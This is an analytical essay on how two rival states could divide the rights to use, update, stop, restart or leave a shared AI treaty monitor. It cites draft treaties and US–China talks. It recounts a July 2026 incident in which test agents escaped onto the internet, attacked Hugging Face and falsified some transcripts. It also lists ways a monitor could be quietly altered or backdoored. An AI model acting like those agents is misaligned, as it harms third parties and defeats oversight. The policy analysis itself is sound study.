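# Who may change, stop or leave an AI system shared by two rival states

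## One AI, two rival governments, and the rights in dispute

A shared AI system is a single system that two states both rely on and both have some authority over. Rival states might want one to monitor compliance with a treaty between them, because each would have reason to doubt a monitor that the other had built and ran alone. No government has announced such an arrangement with a rival. Two governments that wanted one would have to agree on who may change the system, who may switch it off and whether either may leave. Each would have to assume that the other might abuse any powers it gained.

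Suppose two such states, A and B, have signed a treaty limiting the size of the AI models that either may train. The shared system collects records from large data centres in both countries, such as electricity use and chip activity, checks them for signs of a training run above the limit, and sends the same reports to both capitals. Some of its hardware is in A and some is in B. Each government might sometimes want to be able to keep the system from detecting violations, but neither wants the other to have that ability.

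A and B are the system's principals, the parties whose instructions it should follow. How it behaves depends largely on its weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how the model turns an input into an output. Developers set these numbers through training, in which a computer runs the model on many examples, measures how far each output falls short of what the developers want, and adjusts the numbers slightly. Anyone who can read the weights and has the computers to run them can use the model without its developers' permission.

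An update is any change to the system's behaviour, whether made by retraining, which alters the weights, or by new instructions, a new tool or a software patch. An instruction to ignore one building in B could damage the treaty as badly as months of retraining.

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction, modification or shutdown by its principals without resisting or manipulating them. Researchers have also given the idea formal conditions. Corrigibility is difficult with two principals because if A orders a shutdown and B orders the system to carry on, obeying either one means resisting the other.

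### The rights a treaty would have to hand out

A clause giving A and B "joint control" would settle very little, because control over such a system consists of several rights that a treaty can assign separately. The right to use the system covers asking it questions and receiving its reports. The parties must decide whether this right also includes access to the raw records from each other's buildings, which would be valuable to an intelligence service. The right to update the system covers every change in its behaviour, large or small. The right to stop it covers both a full shutdown and a partial one, such as turning off the sensors in a single province. Restarting needs its own rule, because the state that wanted the stop may want to delay the restart, and because someone must choose which version to restart. A state withdraws when it ends its own participation, which need not end the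 system for the other. If B left, A could keep the system running, but it would then monitor only A's own data centres, which would be of little use to A.

A treaty that limits one of these rights but not the others does not achieve much, because a state can use one right to get the effect of another. A state that may update the system but not stop it can get most of the effect of a stop by updating it never to raise an alarm. A state that holds the only right to restart the system can make its rival's brief safety stop permanent. And a state that may withdraw at an hour's notice can in practice stop half the monitoring whenever it likes, whatever the clause on stopping provides.

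Formal authority can also differ from physical control, which is the practical ability to do something or prevent it. If the treaty forbids A to stop the system without B's approval, A can still cut the power to the servers on its territory or send soldiers into the building. The approval requirement constrains A only if something besides the treaty's text leads A to comply.

Two states can choose among only four decision rules for any given right: A alone decides, B alone decides, either may act without the other's approval (a unilateral right), or both must approve (joint consent). Weighting the votes creates no fifth rule, whatever the weights and threshold, unless the states bring in a third party. If A has 60 votes and B has 40, for example, A decides everything under a simple majority, and both must agree under a two-thirds rule.

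A rule about who may stop the system also determines who can keep it running. If either state may stop it, the system runs only while both consent. If stopping it requires joint consent, either state can keep it running against the other's will. No rule about stopping is therefore neutral between a state that wants the system on and one that wants it off. The same is true of updates, because a state that can veto changes can also preserve the current version, including its faults.

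### Why a rival is more than a second user

Many AI systems already take instructions from several people at once. When two rival states share one, however, either may gain from the other's loss, which changes what each right is worth and how its holder is likely to use it. Colleagues who share an assistant may want different things from it, and one may have to wait or give way, but neither normally benefits when the other's work goes wrong. Allied governments argue over money and command, though each usually prefers the other to stay secure.

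A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose A can order a stop that blinds the system for a week. A gains 4 because it can use the week to hide a forbidden training run, and B loses 6. Let λ be the weight that A's government puts on B's gains and losses, so that the stop is worth 4 − 6λ to A. For a very close ally, with λ = 1, the stop is worth −2, so A doesn't order it. For a government indifferent to B, with λ = 0, it is worth 4, so A is tempted. For a rival that counts B's losses partly as its own gains, with λ = −0.5, it is worth 7. That rival would order the stop even if the blind week brought it no direct benefit, or brought it a direct loss of less than 3. We therefore cannot assume that neither state will wreck a system that it also needs.

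It also becomes hard for B to check why A wants to stop the system. B receives the same message whether A's engineers have found a real fault that calls for an immediate stop or A's government wants to move a shipment of chips unseen.

The relationship between the United States and China, the obvious candidates for the roles of A and B, is at least partly of this kind. President Trump told reporters on 20 November 2026 that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI. Four days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions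 should involve humans, Bessent says*. But two states with good reason to share a system cannot be rivals in everything. A and B sign a treaty only if each expects to be better off under it, for instance because both fear the results of an unlimited race. They therefore share an interest in keeping the treaty in force, even though they are opponents over nearly everything it measures.

### Forethought's plan for nine founders

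*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is useful here because it specifies who would hold which power, while most writing on international AI projects stays general. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The note defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system or collection of systems that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Under its proposal, several governments would sponsor and oversee one project to build AGI, hire one or more companies to do the work, and agree to stop frontier training runs outside the project. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, which governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The note is a work in progress and says that many of its specifics are likely to be wrong.

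Nine countries would found the project. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would join because the supply of advanced chips depends on them. The data centres would stand on the founders' territory, half of them in the US, and the leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill switches. If the technique proves feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting the weights would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). Mathematical methods for dividing a secret among several holders can enforce such a threshold. Forethought proposes both the switches and the divided weights because without them the US could take full control of the data centres once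 AGI exists.

Votes, by contrast, follow equity. The US would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for countries "in good standing" (those that refrain from training frontier models of their own), and non-founding members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US can make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. The US can block these, because everyone else together holds only 48%, but it needs another 14.67 points to pass them. All nine founders together have 67%, a third of a point more than they need.

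That narrow margin looks deliberate. If the founders vote together, they can pass any major decision even if every other country objects, because the others' combined 33% is just short of the third needed to block it. But the margin leaves no room for a founder to defect. If the eight smaller founders held equal stakes of about 1.9% each, losing one would reduce the group's total to roughly 65%, and the US would have to find the missing votes among non-founding countries.

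According to the summary of the plan, major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. Each founder counts once, whatever its equity, so six of the nine must agree and any four can block a decision. This test gives the smaller founders most of their protection, because if only votes counted, the other eight founders, with 15% between them, could all oppose a decision and the US could still find the 14.67 points it needs elsewhere.

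The plain-English draft treaty at the end of the note drops the founders' test and requires only the two-thirds vote share. It also omits kill switches and divided weights. A government that signed the draft would get the American majority without the main checks the note proposes against it.

Another gap concerns companies, which may buy equity but may not vote. Forethought describes the US share as 52% of votes, which implies that the total stays at 100 votes whoever holds the equity. If members instead counted only the equity that carries a vote, each point sold to a company would raise the US share. If companies held 22 of the 23 points, the US would have 52 of 78 votes, exactly two thirds, and could pass major decisions alone under the draft treaty. A drafter could fix this in one sentence, but it shows how much a state's protection can depend on how the total is defined.

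Set against the five rights, the plan is generous on some and silent on others.

| Right | Rule for the nine founders | China as a non-founding member |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Deploying a model is a major decision | Votes with whatever equity it buys |
| Update | Basic aims and constraints are major decisions; the US can settle other changes alone | Votes with whatever equity it buys |
| Stop | Leaders of all nine have access to kill switches | No kill switch |
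| Restart | No rule, though decrypting the weights takes six of nine | No part of the weights |
| Withdraw | No rule | No rule |

The row on updates leaves out a difficulty with retraining. The draft treaty would have members decide by supermajority on constraints, such as those that keep the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Retraining could change how the system behaves without changing those written constraints, and it might count as an ordinary decision. The smaller founders would get a say only if the members treated each retrained version as a new deployment.

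The note does not specify whether one leader's decision to stop the system would halt every data centre or only some. Forethought doubts that Washington would accept the switches at all. A footnote in the newsletter edition of the same text, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, describes a milder variant, which the author credits to Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the project's chips and could destroy its share at any time if it thought others were breaking the agreement.

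The variant constrains the US less, and it also changes what kind of right the founder has. A kill switch could halt the whole project and leave it able to resume, whereas destroying one's own chips permanently removes a share of the computing power, perhaps a small one. The remaining machines could keep running the model if their owners could still decrypt the weights. The founder's power to stop the system therefore becomes closer to a power to leave it and withdraw its contribution. This may be a weak threat against a dominant partner, because a country with 2% of the chips removes only 2% of the capacity. It would be a considerably stronger threat for A and B, which each have half the hardware.

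All nine founders are allies or close partners of the United States, and several already share intelligence with one another. Forethought encourages China to join, but only as a non-founding member, because it presumes the US would refuse to have China as a founder. It leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make Chinese membership more likely. China would have votes in proportion to its equity, and even if it bought the entire 23% on offer, it could not block a major decision alone. It would also agree to seek the project's approval before training any model above a set amount of computing, 10^27 operations in the draft. It is hard to see why a government that regards itself as the other leading power in AI would accept a junior investor's terms, except to avoid exclusion from AI-related trade, which countries not in good standing would risk under the plan.

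Forethought concedes that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. It compares the plan with a global project under the United Nations, which it considers more legitimate and more likely to include China, but less feasible and more prone to stalemate in the Security Council. The author has since become more hesitant about the whole idea, for reasons unrelated to China. A rapid acceleration of AI through software alone now seems to him less likely to be dramatic, and ordinary commercial incentives seem more likely to make AI systems safe.

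The plan therefore helps A and B mainly by offering devices they could borrow, namely its switches, divided weights and double voting test. Its voting thresholds would not work the same way for two states. A rule of six out of nine lets a group act without any one member's consent, so no single state can seize the system and no smaller founder can paralyse it. With only two founders, a two-thirds rule requires both to agree, which gives each a veto.

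### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but the talks fall far short of arrangements for a shared system. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a US–China dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a bilateral channel to communicate about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue. They had already held a first session and agreed to hold the next before the end of November, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

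On 10 November Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to include exchanges on evaluating advanced models before release, preserving human control, and a direct line for reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the line was working yet. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI always under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks contained that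 agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but without details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. These accounts do not establish whether the dialogue held its November session.

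Both governments have endorsed human control of AI. They can easily agree on this while each state runs its own systems, because each can read it as control by its own officials. In a shared system, the humans would answer to two governments, and the principle does not settle which one they should obey. Neither the September agreement nor the public statements from Shenzhen address that question. They provide for exchanging views and passing on warnings, but give neither state a right to use, update or stop an AI system that the other controls.

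## Stopping and restarting the system: should one state's order be enough?

A majority of two equal voters requires both of them. A treaty that treats A and B as equals can therefore use one of two simple rules. Under the either-state rule, one government's order stops the shared system. Under the both-state rule, the system runs until both governments order it to stop. When the governments disagree, only a third party, a lottery, or a time limit after which one outcome takes effect by default can produce a different result from the one the rule gives.

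Drafters who want to reassure great powers tend to choose consensus. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligent AI. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's executive council. All the council's "proactive" decisions would need consensus, so a proposal would lapse if either member objected. This rule is reassuring when the proposal is a new policy, but it would also let either state keep a faulty system running by objecting to a proposal to stop it.

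### How often each rule would fail

Suppose the two governments review the system once a week. Let f be the chance that a government orders a stop in a week when the system is working properly, and m the chance that it doesn't order one in a week when a stop is necessary. Assume for now that both governments are honest, have the same f and m, and make their mistakes independently.

Under the either-state rule, a needless stop occurs unless both governments refrain from ordering one, so its probability is 1 − (1 − f)². A necessary stop fails to occur only if neither government orders it, which has probability m². Under the both-state rule, a needless stop requires false alarms from both governments, which has probability f². A necessary stop fails to occur if either government fails to order it, so the probability of a miss is 1 − (1 − m)².

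The number m covers two kinds of failure. Conitzer points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that people must judge correctly whether to shut an AI system down and then act on that judgment, though they may prefer to keep enjoying its benefits. If a government recognises 90% of necessary stops and acts on 90% of those, it misses 19% in total, so its m is 0.19.

Take f = 0.10 and m = 0.20. Two of the tie-breakers can go through the same calculation.

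| Rule | Chance of a stop when none is necessary | Chance of no stop when one is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Either state may stop the system | 19% | 4% |
| Both states must agree | 1% | 36% |
| A coin toss settles disagreements | 10% | 20% |
| Majority of three, with an equally reliable third party | 2.8% | 10.4% |

Which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a stop is necessary in 5% of weeks, and a missed stop does C times as much harm as a needless one. Counting a needless stop as 1 unit of harm, the either-state rule causes an average of 0.95 × 0.19 + 0.05 × 0.04C units a week, or 0.1805 + 0.002C. The both-state rule causes 0.0095 + 0.018C. The two are equal when C is about 10.7, and the either-state rule does less harm when C is higher.

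The rules give different results only in weeks when exactly one government wants a stop. With these numbers, that government is right only about 8.6% of the time, so the either-state rule in effect stops the system on a roughly one-in-twelve chance that something is wrong. This may be sensible if the fault could reveal one state's secrets to the other, but it's excessive if most faults are small and each stop means losing a week of monitoring. The case for the either-state rule weakens as serious faults become rarer. If only 1% of weeks called for a stop, a missed stop would have to do about 56 times as much harm as a needless one to justify the rule.

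A coin toss has the same error rates as one government deciding alone. It never does less expected harm than the better of the two simple rules, though a government planning to exploit a stop could not be sure of getting one. A third voter helps much more. With these numbers, a majority vote of three does less expected harm than either simple rule whenever a missed stop is between about 1.3 and 48 times as harmful as a needless one. But the third voter would need its own access to the evidence and no stake in the result, and both rivals would have to believe it had no stake.

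Nobody has measured f or m for governments. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives rough evidence that missed stops are common. Perez, a law professor, had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of harm from AI. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis. That figure can't be used as m, because a database of harmful incidents will tend to leave out faults that someone stopped in time. The database also can't be used to estimate how often people stop systems that are working properly.

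### Shared blind spots

The two states are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because both governments read the same reports from the shared system. If a fault leaves the reports looking normal, A and B will probably both miss it. Suppose their misses have a correlation of 0.5, while their false alarms remain independent. The chance that both miss is then m² + 0.5m(1 − m), which is 12% instead of 4%. The chance that at least one misses falls from 36% to 28%. Giving a second government the power to stop the system now adds less protection, and a missed stop must do about 21 times as much harm as a needless one before the either-state rule is the better choice. Each state would benefit from keeping some evidence of its own, such as satellite images or separate power readings.

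People who share a right to stop something may also wait for one another. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and became caught in the steps. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though any of them could have. He died ten days later. Such inaction seems unusual. Perez cites a study of public conflicts in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten. But governments have a reason to hesitate that commuters do not, because a state that stops a treaty monitor may be accused of hiding something.

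### A harmed state and a cheating state

Good faith is harder to defend as an assumption than independence. Suppose a fault makes the system leak A's confidential records to B. B gains from the leak, so it has no reason to agree to a stop. If both states must agree, the leak continues, however clearly A proves it. This is the strongest reason to give each state the right to stop the system alone. A government will be reluctant to sign away its power to stop something that is harming it, and if it did sign, it would probably cut the electricity anyway. A treaty that recognises the right can at least oblige A to notify B, preserve the records and admit inspectors. Forethought's proposal to give kill switches to the leaders of all nine founders is one version of this right.

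The same right lets A report an imaginary fault and run a forbidden training job while the monitor is off. How much A could achieve depends on the limit in the treaty. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. They measure computing power in H100s, Nvidia AI chips that can each perform 989 trillion operations a second at the usual precision. Forethought's draft would require approval only above 10^27 operations, a thousand times higher. If the chips work at half their top speed, the times needed to reach each limit are as follows.

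| H100 chips in use | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 56 hours | 6.4 years |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 234 days |
| 1,000,000 | 34 minutes | 23 days |

These times assume that a training run starts from zero when the monitor is switched off. A government could instead train openly to just below the limit and do only the rest during the stop. It could also save a partly trained model and resume later, so several short stops would work as well as one long one. Even so, a treaty with the higher limit could survive a stop of several days, while one with the lower limit could fail in an afternoon. A and B should therefore negotiate the stopping rule and the training limit together.

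Bad faith also makes f and m depend on the rule. Suppose that, under the either-state rule, each government orders a self-serving stop in 30% of the trouble-free weeks in which it would otherwise have done nothing. Its f then rises from 0.10 to 0.37, and the system is shut down in about 60% of trouble-free weeks. If f stays at 0.10 under the both-state rule, a missed stop must now do about 35 times as much harm as a needless one to justify the either-state rule. Under the both-state rule, either government can always block a needed stop by refusing dishonestly, although a false alarm has no effect unless the other government joins in. In the case of the leak, B's m is effectively 1.

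### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents are systems that act through software tools as well as produce text. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had disabled some safeguards to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The incident is useful here because there are dates for each stage of recognising and stopping a harmful system, in a case where the operator had no rival to deceive.

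OpenAI gave its account in a technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers the week of 7 to 13 July. METR is a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, and two of its staff worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a test and advise that they need not stop it. |
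| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from the agents brings down an internal service. Investigators find that it has suffered a serious compromise and take it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its tests after repairs. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
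| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI shows no apparent link to Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved, informs Hugging Face and blocks the test. |
| 23 July | OpenAI staff report that they have shut down all work using the main model's family. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from that family. |

OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents nine days after the intrusion began and 23 days after the June alert. It took another nine days to shut down the last known version. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

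Perez observes that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and stopped it without knowing where it came from. This supports giving the harmed party a right to act without the operator's agreement. But acting alone has limits, because Hugging Face could protect only its own machines. Agents were still running at OpenAI on 19 July, when they regained administrator access to one of the company's internal services.

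If A had been running the agents and B had been the victim, B would have complained on 16 July and A would have replied, truthfully, that it knew of no connection. B could not have known whether A was lying. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and concluded, "This would be an international crisis."

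The episode is limited evidence about a treaty monitor, because the agents were experimental and ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI believes that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. METR did not check this, because OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were outside its remit. Still, the records of such an incident may be unreliable. METR estimated that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although every case it found was small.

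OpenAI's staff should now respond to a severe alert by pausing the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule leads to more needless stops but fewer missed ones, which is reasonable when everyone involved works for the same company. A and B could similarly pause their system unless both governments confirmed a false alarm. But a government that wanted a pause could then get one by not answering.

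### What a stopped monitor should still do

The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to halt it "in a safe state". Perez objects that the Act leaves open who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and when operation may resume. He surveyed forty laws and other instruments for governing AI and found binding requirements on stopping a system in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when to restart.

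A factory robot is usually safe once it stops moving, but other machines can be dangerous if they stop abruptly. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where a sudden halt can cause the release that operators wanted to prevent. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends the concern to AI systems built into power grids, communications or finance, where switching the AI off could be enormously disruptive. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a full shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

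When A and B's monitor shuts down, each state loses its assurance that the other is complying, but the loss is not equal. If A has ten times as many chips as B, it can do ten times as much forbidden training during the shutdown. A shutdown therefore favours the state with more chips, or the one more willing to cheat. It may also alarm a government that has done nothing wrong, because its officials will have to guess what the other side is doing.

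A better safe state would switch off the AI model and leave the instruments running. The model would stop analysing records, sending instructions and using the network. Simple meters would keep recording electricity use and chip activity, and store the readings in sealed equipment in both countries. Both capitals would receive immediate notice of the stop and the reason for it. The operators would preserve the weights and logs so that investigators could find the fault.

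This division would resolve much of the dispute over unilateral stops. Most of the harm a faulty AI could do comes from its actions, its access to networks and its handling of secrets, and one state's order would stop all three. A cheating state would gain much less from such a stop than from a full blackout, because the meters would still record its power use. The treaty could then require both states' consent to switch off the meters.

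Meters are only a partial answer. Those in A stand in buildings that A controls, and A might claim that a meter was itself leaking secrets. Meters also show less than the full monitor about what the chips are doing. Analysts could examine the stored readings later, but with a limit of 10^24 operations, they might discover a forbidden model only after it existed.

The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a stricter remedy for inadequate verification, which is to turn the chips off and have inspectors check them. If A and B adopted it, stopping the monitor would also stop the large data centres it watched. A would gain no hidden training time from a false alarm and would lose the use of its own chips. If A counted half of B's loss as its own gain, as in the earlier calculation, it would order a needless stop only if B lost more than twice as much as A did. This protects two states with similar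 AI industries fairly well, but if B had most of the chips, A could use false alarms to keep them idle.

### Restricting a single state's order

Treaty drafters could also narrow the unilateral right by letting each state stop only the part of the system on its own territory, much as the variant of Forethought's plan lets each founder destroy only its own chips. Local stops work well for a system that acts in both countries, because A can protect itself without interrupting the service in B. They work badly for a monitor, because A could stop the part that watches it.

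Local stops also require a system that the operators can divide. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models. Perez recounts that Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. If A and B want to stop only part of their system, they will have to build it in separable parts from the beginning.

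A time limit on each stop prevents one false alarm from ending the monitoring altogether. The treaty could let either state stop the system for 72 hours, after which it would restart unless both agreed to an extension. The treaty would also have to cap the total, because short stops add up. Suppose each state could use one 72-hour stop every quarter, or 288 hours a year. In that time, a state with 100,000 H100 chips could complete about 51 training runs of 10^24 operations, but only about 5% of a run of 10^27.

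A 72-hour stop may be too short to find a real fault. OpenAI needed nine days to recognise that its agents were responsible, even with access to its own records. But a stop long enough for a proper investigation could easily allow time for a forbidden training run, at least if the limit on training is low. Time limits on stops are therefore much easier to accept if the meters keep running.

If A's order took effect only after 24 hours, B would have warning and could send inspectors, read the meters and check the seals before the system stopped. A could still cheat, but B would know when to look. An emergency might not allow 24 hours, though. According to OpenAI, its agents went from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A delay is therefore sensible for an order to switch off the instruments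 but dangerous for an order to stop the AI model.

Inspectors could take over while the model is off, but they would need to be on site already. The plan by Scher and colleagues would put them there, since it initially gives inspectors continuous physical access to chips. A council that acts by consensus can't be relied on to send inspectors after a disputed stop, because the state under suspicion could object. The treaty would have to give them authority automatically as soon as the system stopped.

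Inspectors replacing a treaty monitor would also need a job that people can do without AI. METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they often found unreliable. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The inspectors could not review everything the monitor normally reviews, but they could read power meters, check seals and confirm that chips were off.

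OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from the published findings. METR considered the company very forthcoming and said it had made no important redactions beyond those METR noted in its report. Inspectors in a rival's data centre could not count on such cooperation, so the host state should not decide what they may examine or report.

### Who may restart the system

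If B could restart the system alone, it could cancel A's stop within minutes, so a right to stop needs some protection against an early restart. Requiring joint consent would provide it, but this amounts to the either-state stopping rule in another form, because the system stays off for as long as one government wants it off. If two honest governments each wrongly and independently refuse at 10% of weekly reviews, both will agree at 81% of them, and a repaired system will restart after about 1.2 reviews on average. A dishonest government can refuse at every review, turning a temporary stop into a permanent exit without the notice or penalties that a withdrawal clause might impose.

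Arms control offers an example of an open-ended suspension. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that Russia announced it was suspending its participation in New START, the 2010 treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, before the treaty expired. Russia alleged that the United States was not complying. Either A or B could make the same allegation against the other to justify refusing a restart, even without believing it.

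Restarting too early is also dangerous. OpenAI approved new tests on 7 July, two days after finding the compromise of its internal service. Its engineers had repaired the flaw they knew about, but the agents found another and were on the internet the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate that agents had been communicating with one another, so OpenAI had fixed the fault without understanding the behaviour that led to it. Conitzer also worries that operators who want the system's work may be tempted to respond to each shutdown by making the next one harder.

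In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes that technical staff as well as leaders could order an emergency pause in a project run by the US government. The project could pass certain checkpoints only after making an affirmative safety case, a reasoned demonstration that the next stage is safe. A and B could adopt this stricter test and require a safety case before every restart. But they have no shared superior to decide whether a case is good enough, as a board can within one government, so the state that wants the system off can reject every case.

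The two states can reduce disputes by agreeing in advance what a case for restarting must contain. It might have to identify the fault, reproduce it in a test, show that the repair prevents it, and account for what the system was doing before the stop. The restart could then proceed in stages. Anthropic restored access to its models in stages in June 2026, after training a filter against the weakness the government had cited. The last stage came on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. But that dispute involved one government and a company under its jurisdiction, not two parties with equal vetoes over the restart.

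The treaty must cover the case where A and B never agree to restart the system. An automatic restart after a fixed period would protect B from obstruction by A, but it could bring back a system that was harming A. Keeping the model off is the safer default if the meters are running and inspectors are at work, because A then gains little by refusing to restart it. But if the stop also turned off the meters, a cheating state could avoid being observed for as long as it withheld consent. Requiring joint consent to restart is therefore acceptable only if neither state can turn off the meters alone.

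## Updates and retraining: what joint consent can and cannot check

Repairing the system before a restart means changing it, and changes are harder to notice than stops. B would know within minutes if A stopped the monitor, but if A altered how the monitor judges A's own data centres, B might keep receiving ordinary-looking reports for years. Requiring joint consent for every update protects B only if B can tell what it is approving, and it also lets B refuse a repair that A urgently needs.

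### Why a rule about weights is too narrow

If a treaty required joint consent only for changes to the weights, state A could still try to make the monitor miss a training run at one of its sites. It could add a line to the system's instructions telling it to treat readings from that site as equipment tests. It could adjust the tool that converts electricity use into an estimate of computing. If the tool underestimates by 20%, a run of 1.25 × 10^24 operations appears as 10^24. State A could also delete the site from the register of data centres that the system consults, or install a patch that discards any record arriving more than an hour late and then send the records late. Or it could leave the current model alone and train a successor, whose weights would be new rather than changed.

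Defining an update as any change to the system's behaviour closes these gaps, but the treaty also needs a way to apply that definition. A change could count as an update if it could make the system send a different report from the same data centre records. This test also covers reference data that must change often, such as the register, which needs a new entry whenever a data centre opens. The states could approve a procedure for adding and removing entries, perhaps with an inspector from each side checking every one, and reserve their vetoes for changes to the procedure.

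A successor needs approval before its training begins. If A presents a finished model, B can only accept it or keep using the ageing one, and B will have missed its best chance to see how A made it.

### One update from proposal to reversal

If both states start installing a new chip that does the same work with half the electricity, the monitor will count only half of the computing those chips do, because it estimates computing partly from power use. State A might then propose retraining the monitor on records from the new chips. Both states should want this update, but each step requires them to show each other something they would prefer to keep private.

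| Step | What both states must see | What a state would rather hide |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The fault, the evidence for it and everything that would change | Other weaknesses it has found and might exploit |
| Data selection | Every record in the training set, its origin and the reasons for leaving others out | Detailed records of what its chips do |
| Training | The starting weights, the settings and a log of the run | Training methods that its own companies use |
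| Testing | The results, with enough access for each state to run its own tests | Its test questions, since the other state could train the model to pass them |
| Approval | The exact version that each state tested | Intelligence behind a refusal |
| Installation | Evidence that machines in both countries run the approved version | The layout and defences of its data centres |
| Reversal | A complete copy of the previous version and the reason for returning to it | Any fault in the new version that it has been exploiting |

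Choosing the training data is probably the hardest step, because the monitor needs real records to learn what the new chips look like in use, and those records might reveal what each country is computing. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists the exposure of sensitive information among the main risks of joint research, and warns that a leading state may hold back because the work could help its rival catch up. The states could train the monitor on records from test sites that run only agreed workloads, but it might then do worse at real sites.

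If B tests updates with secret questions, it can reject any update by claiming that the model failed. If it publishes the questions in advance, A can prepare the model for them. B could instead lodge a hash of its questions before it receives the model. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If B then rejected the update, it would have to reveal the questions, and A could use the hash to confirm that B had not written them after receiving the model. B could not reuse those questions, which gives it a small reason not to reject updates frivolously.

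Both governments approve a particular hash, and digital signatures can keep the machines from loading any package with a different hash. The approved package should include the instructions, tools and reference data as well as the weights, because otherwise A could install the approved model with different instructions.

### The argument for a veto, and its premise

Each state fears the other's updates because an update can change whose interests the system favours. Bucknall and colleagues mention that a partner might place backdoors, or hidden means of access, in infrastructure that rivals build together. State A would need to make only a small change. The monitor could work perfectly in B and fail in A only on the few records that matter, so B would not know it had a reason to complain.

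The case for joint consent is stronger for updates than for stops. A stop does harm mostly while the system is off, and B can take precautions during that time. An update that makes the system secretly favor one state keeps doing harm until someone finds it. If A could update the system alone, B would have to treat every report the system sent from A's territory as if it came from A's government, and the shared system would no longer serve its purpose.

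The argument depends on a veto-holder being able to recognise a bad update. Hidden behaviour can survive testing, so good test results do not prove that a model has none. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how often a careful auditor finds such behaviour.

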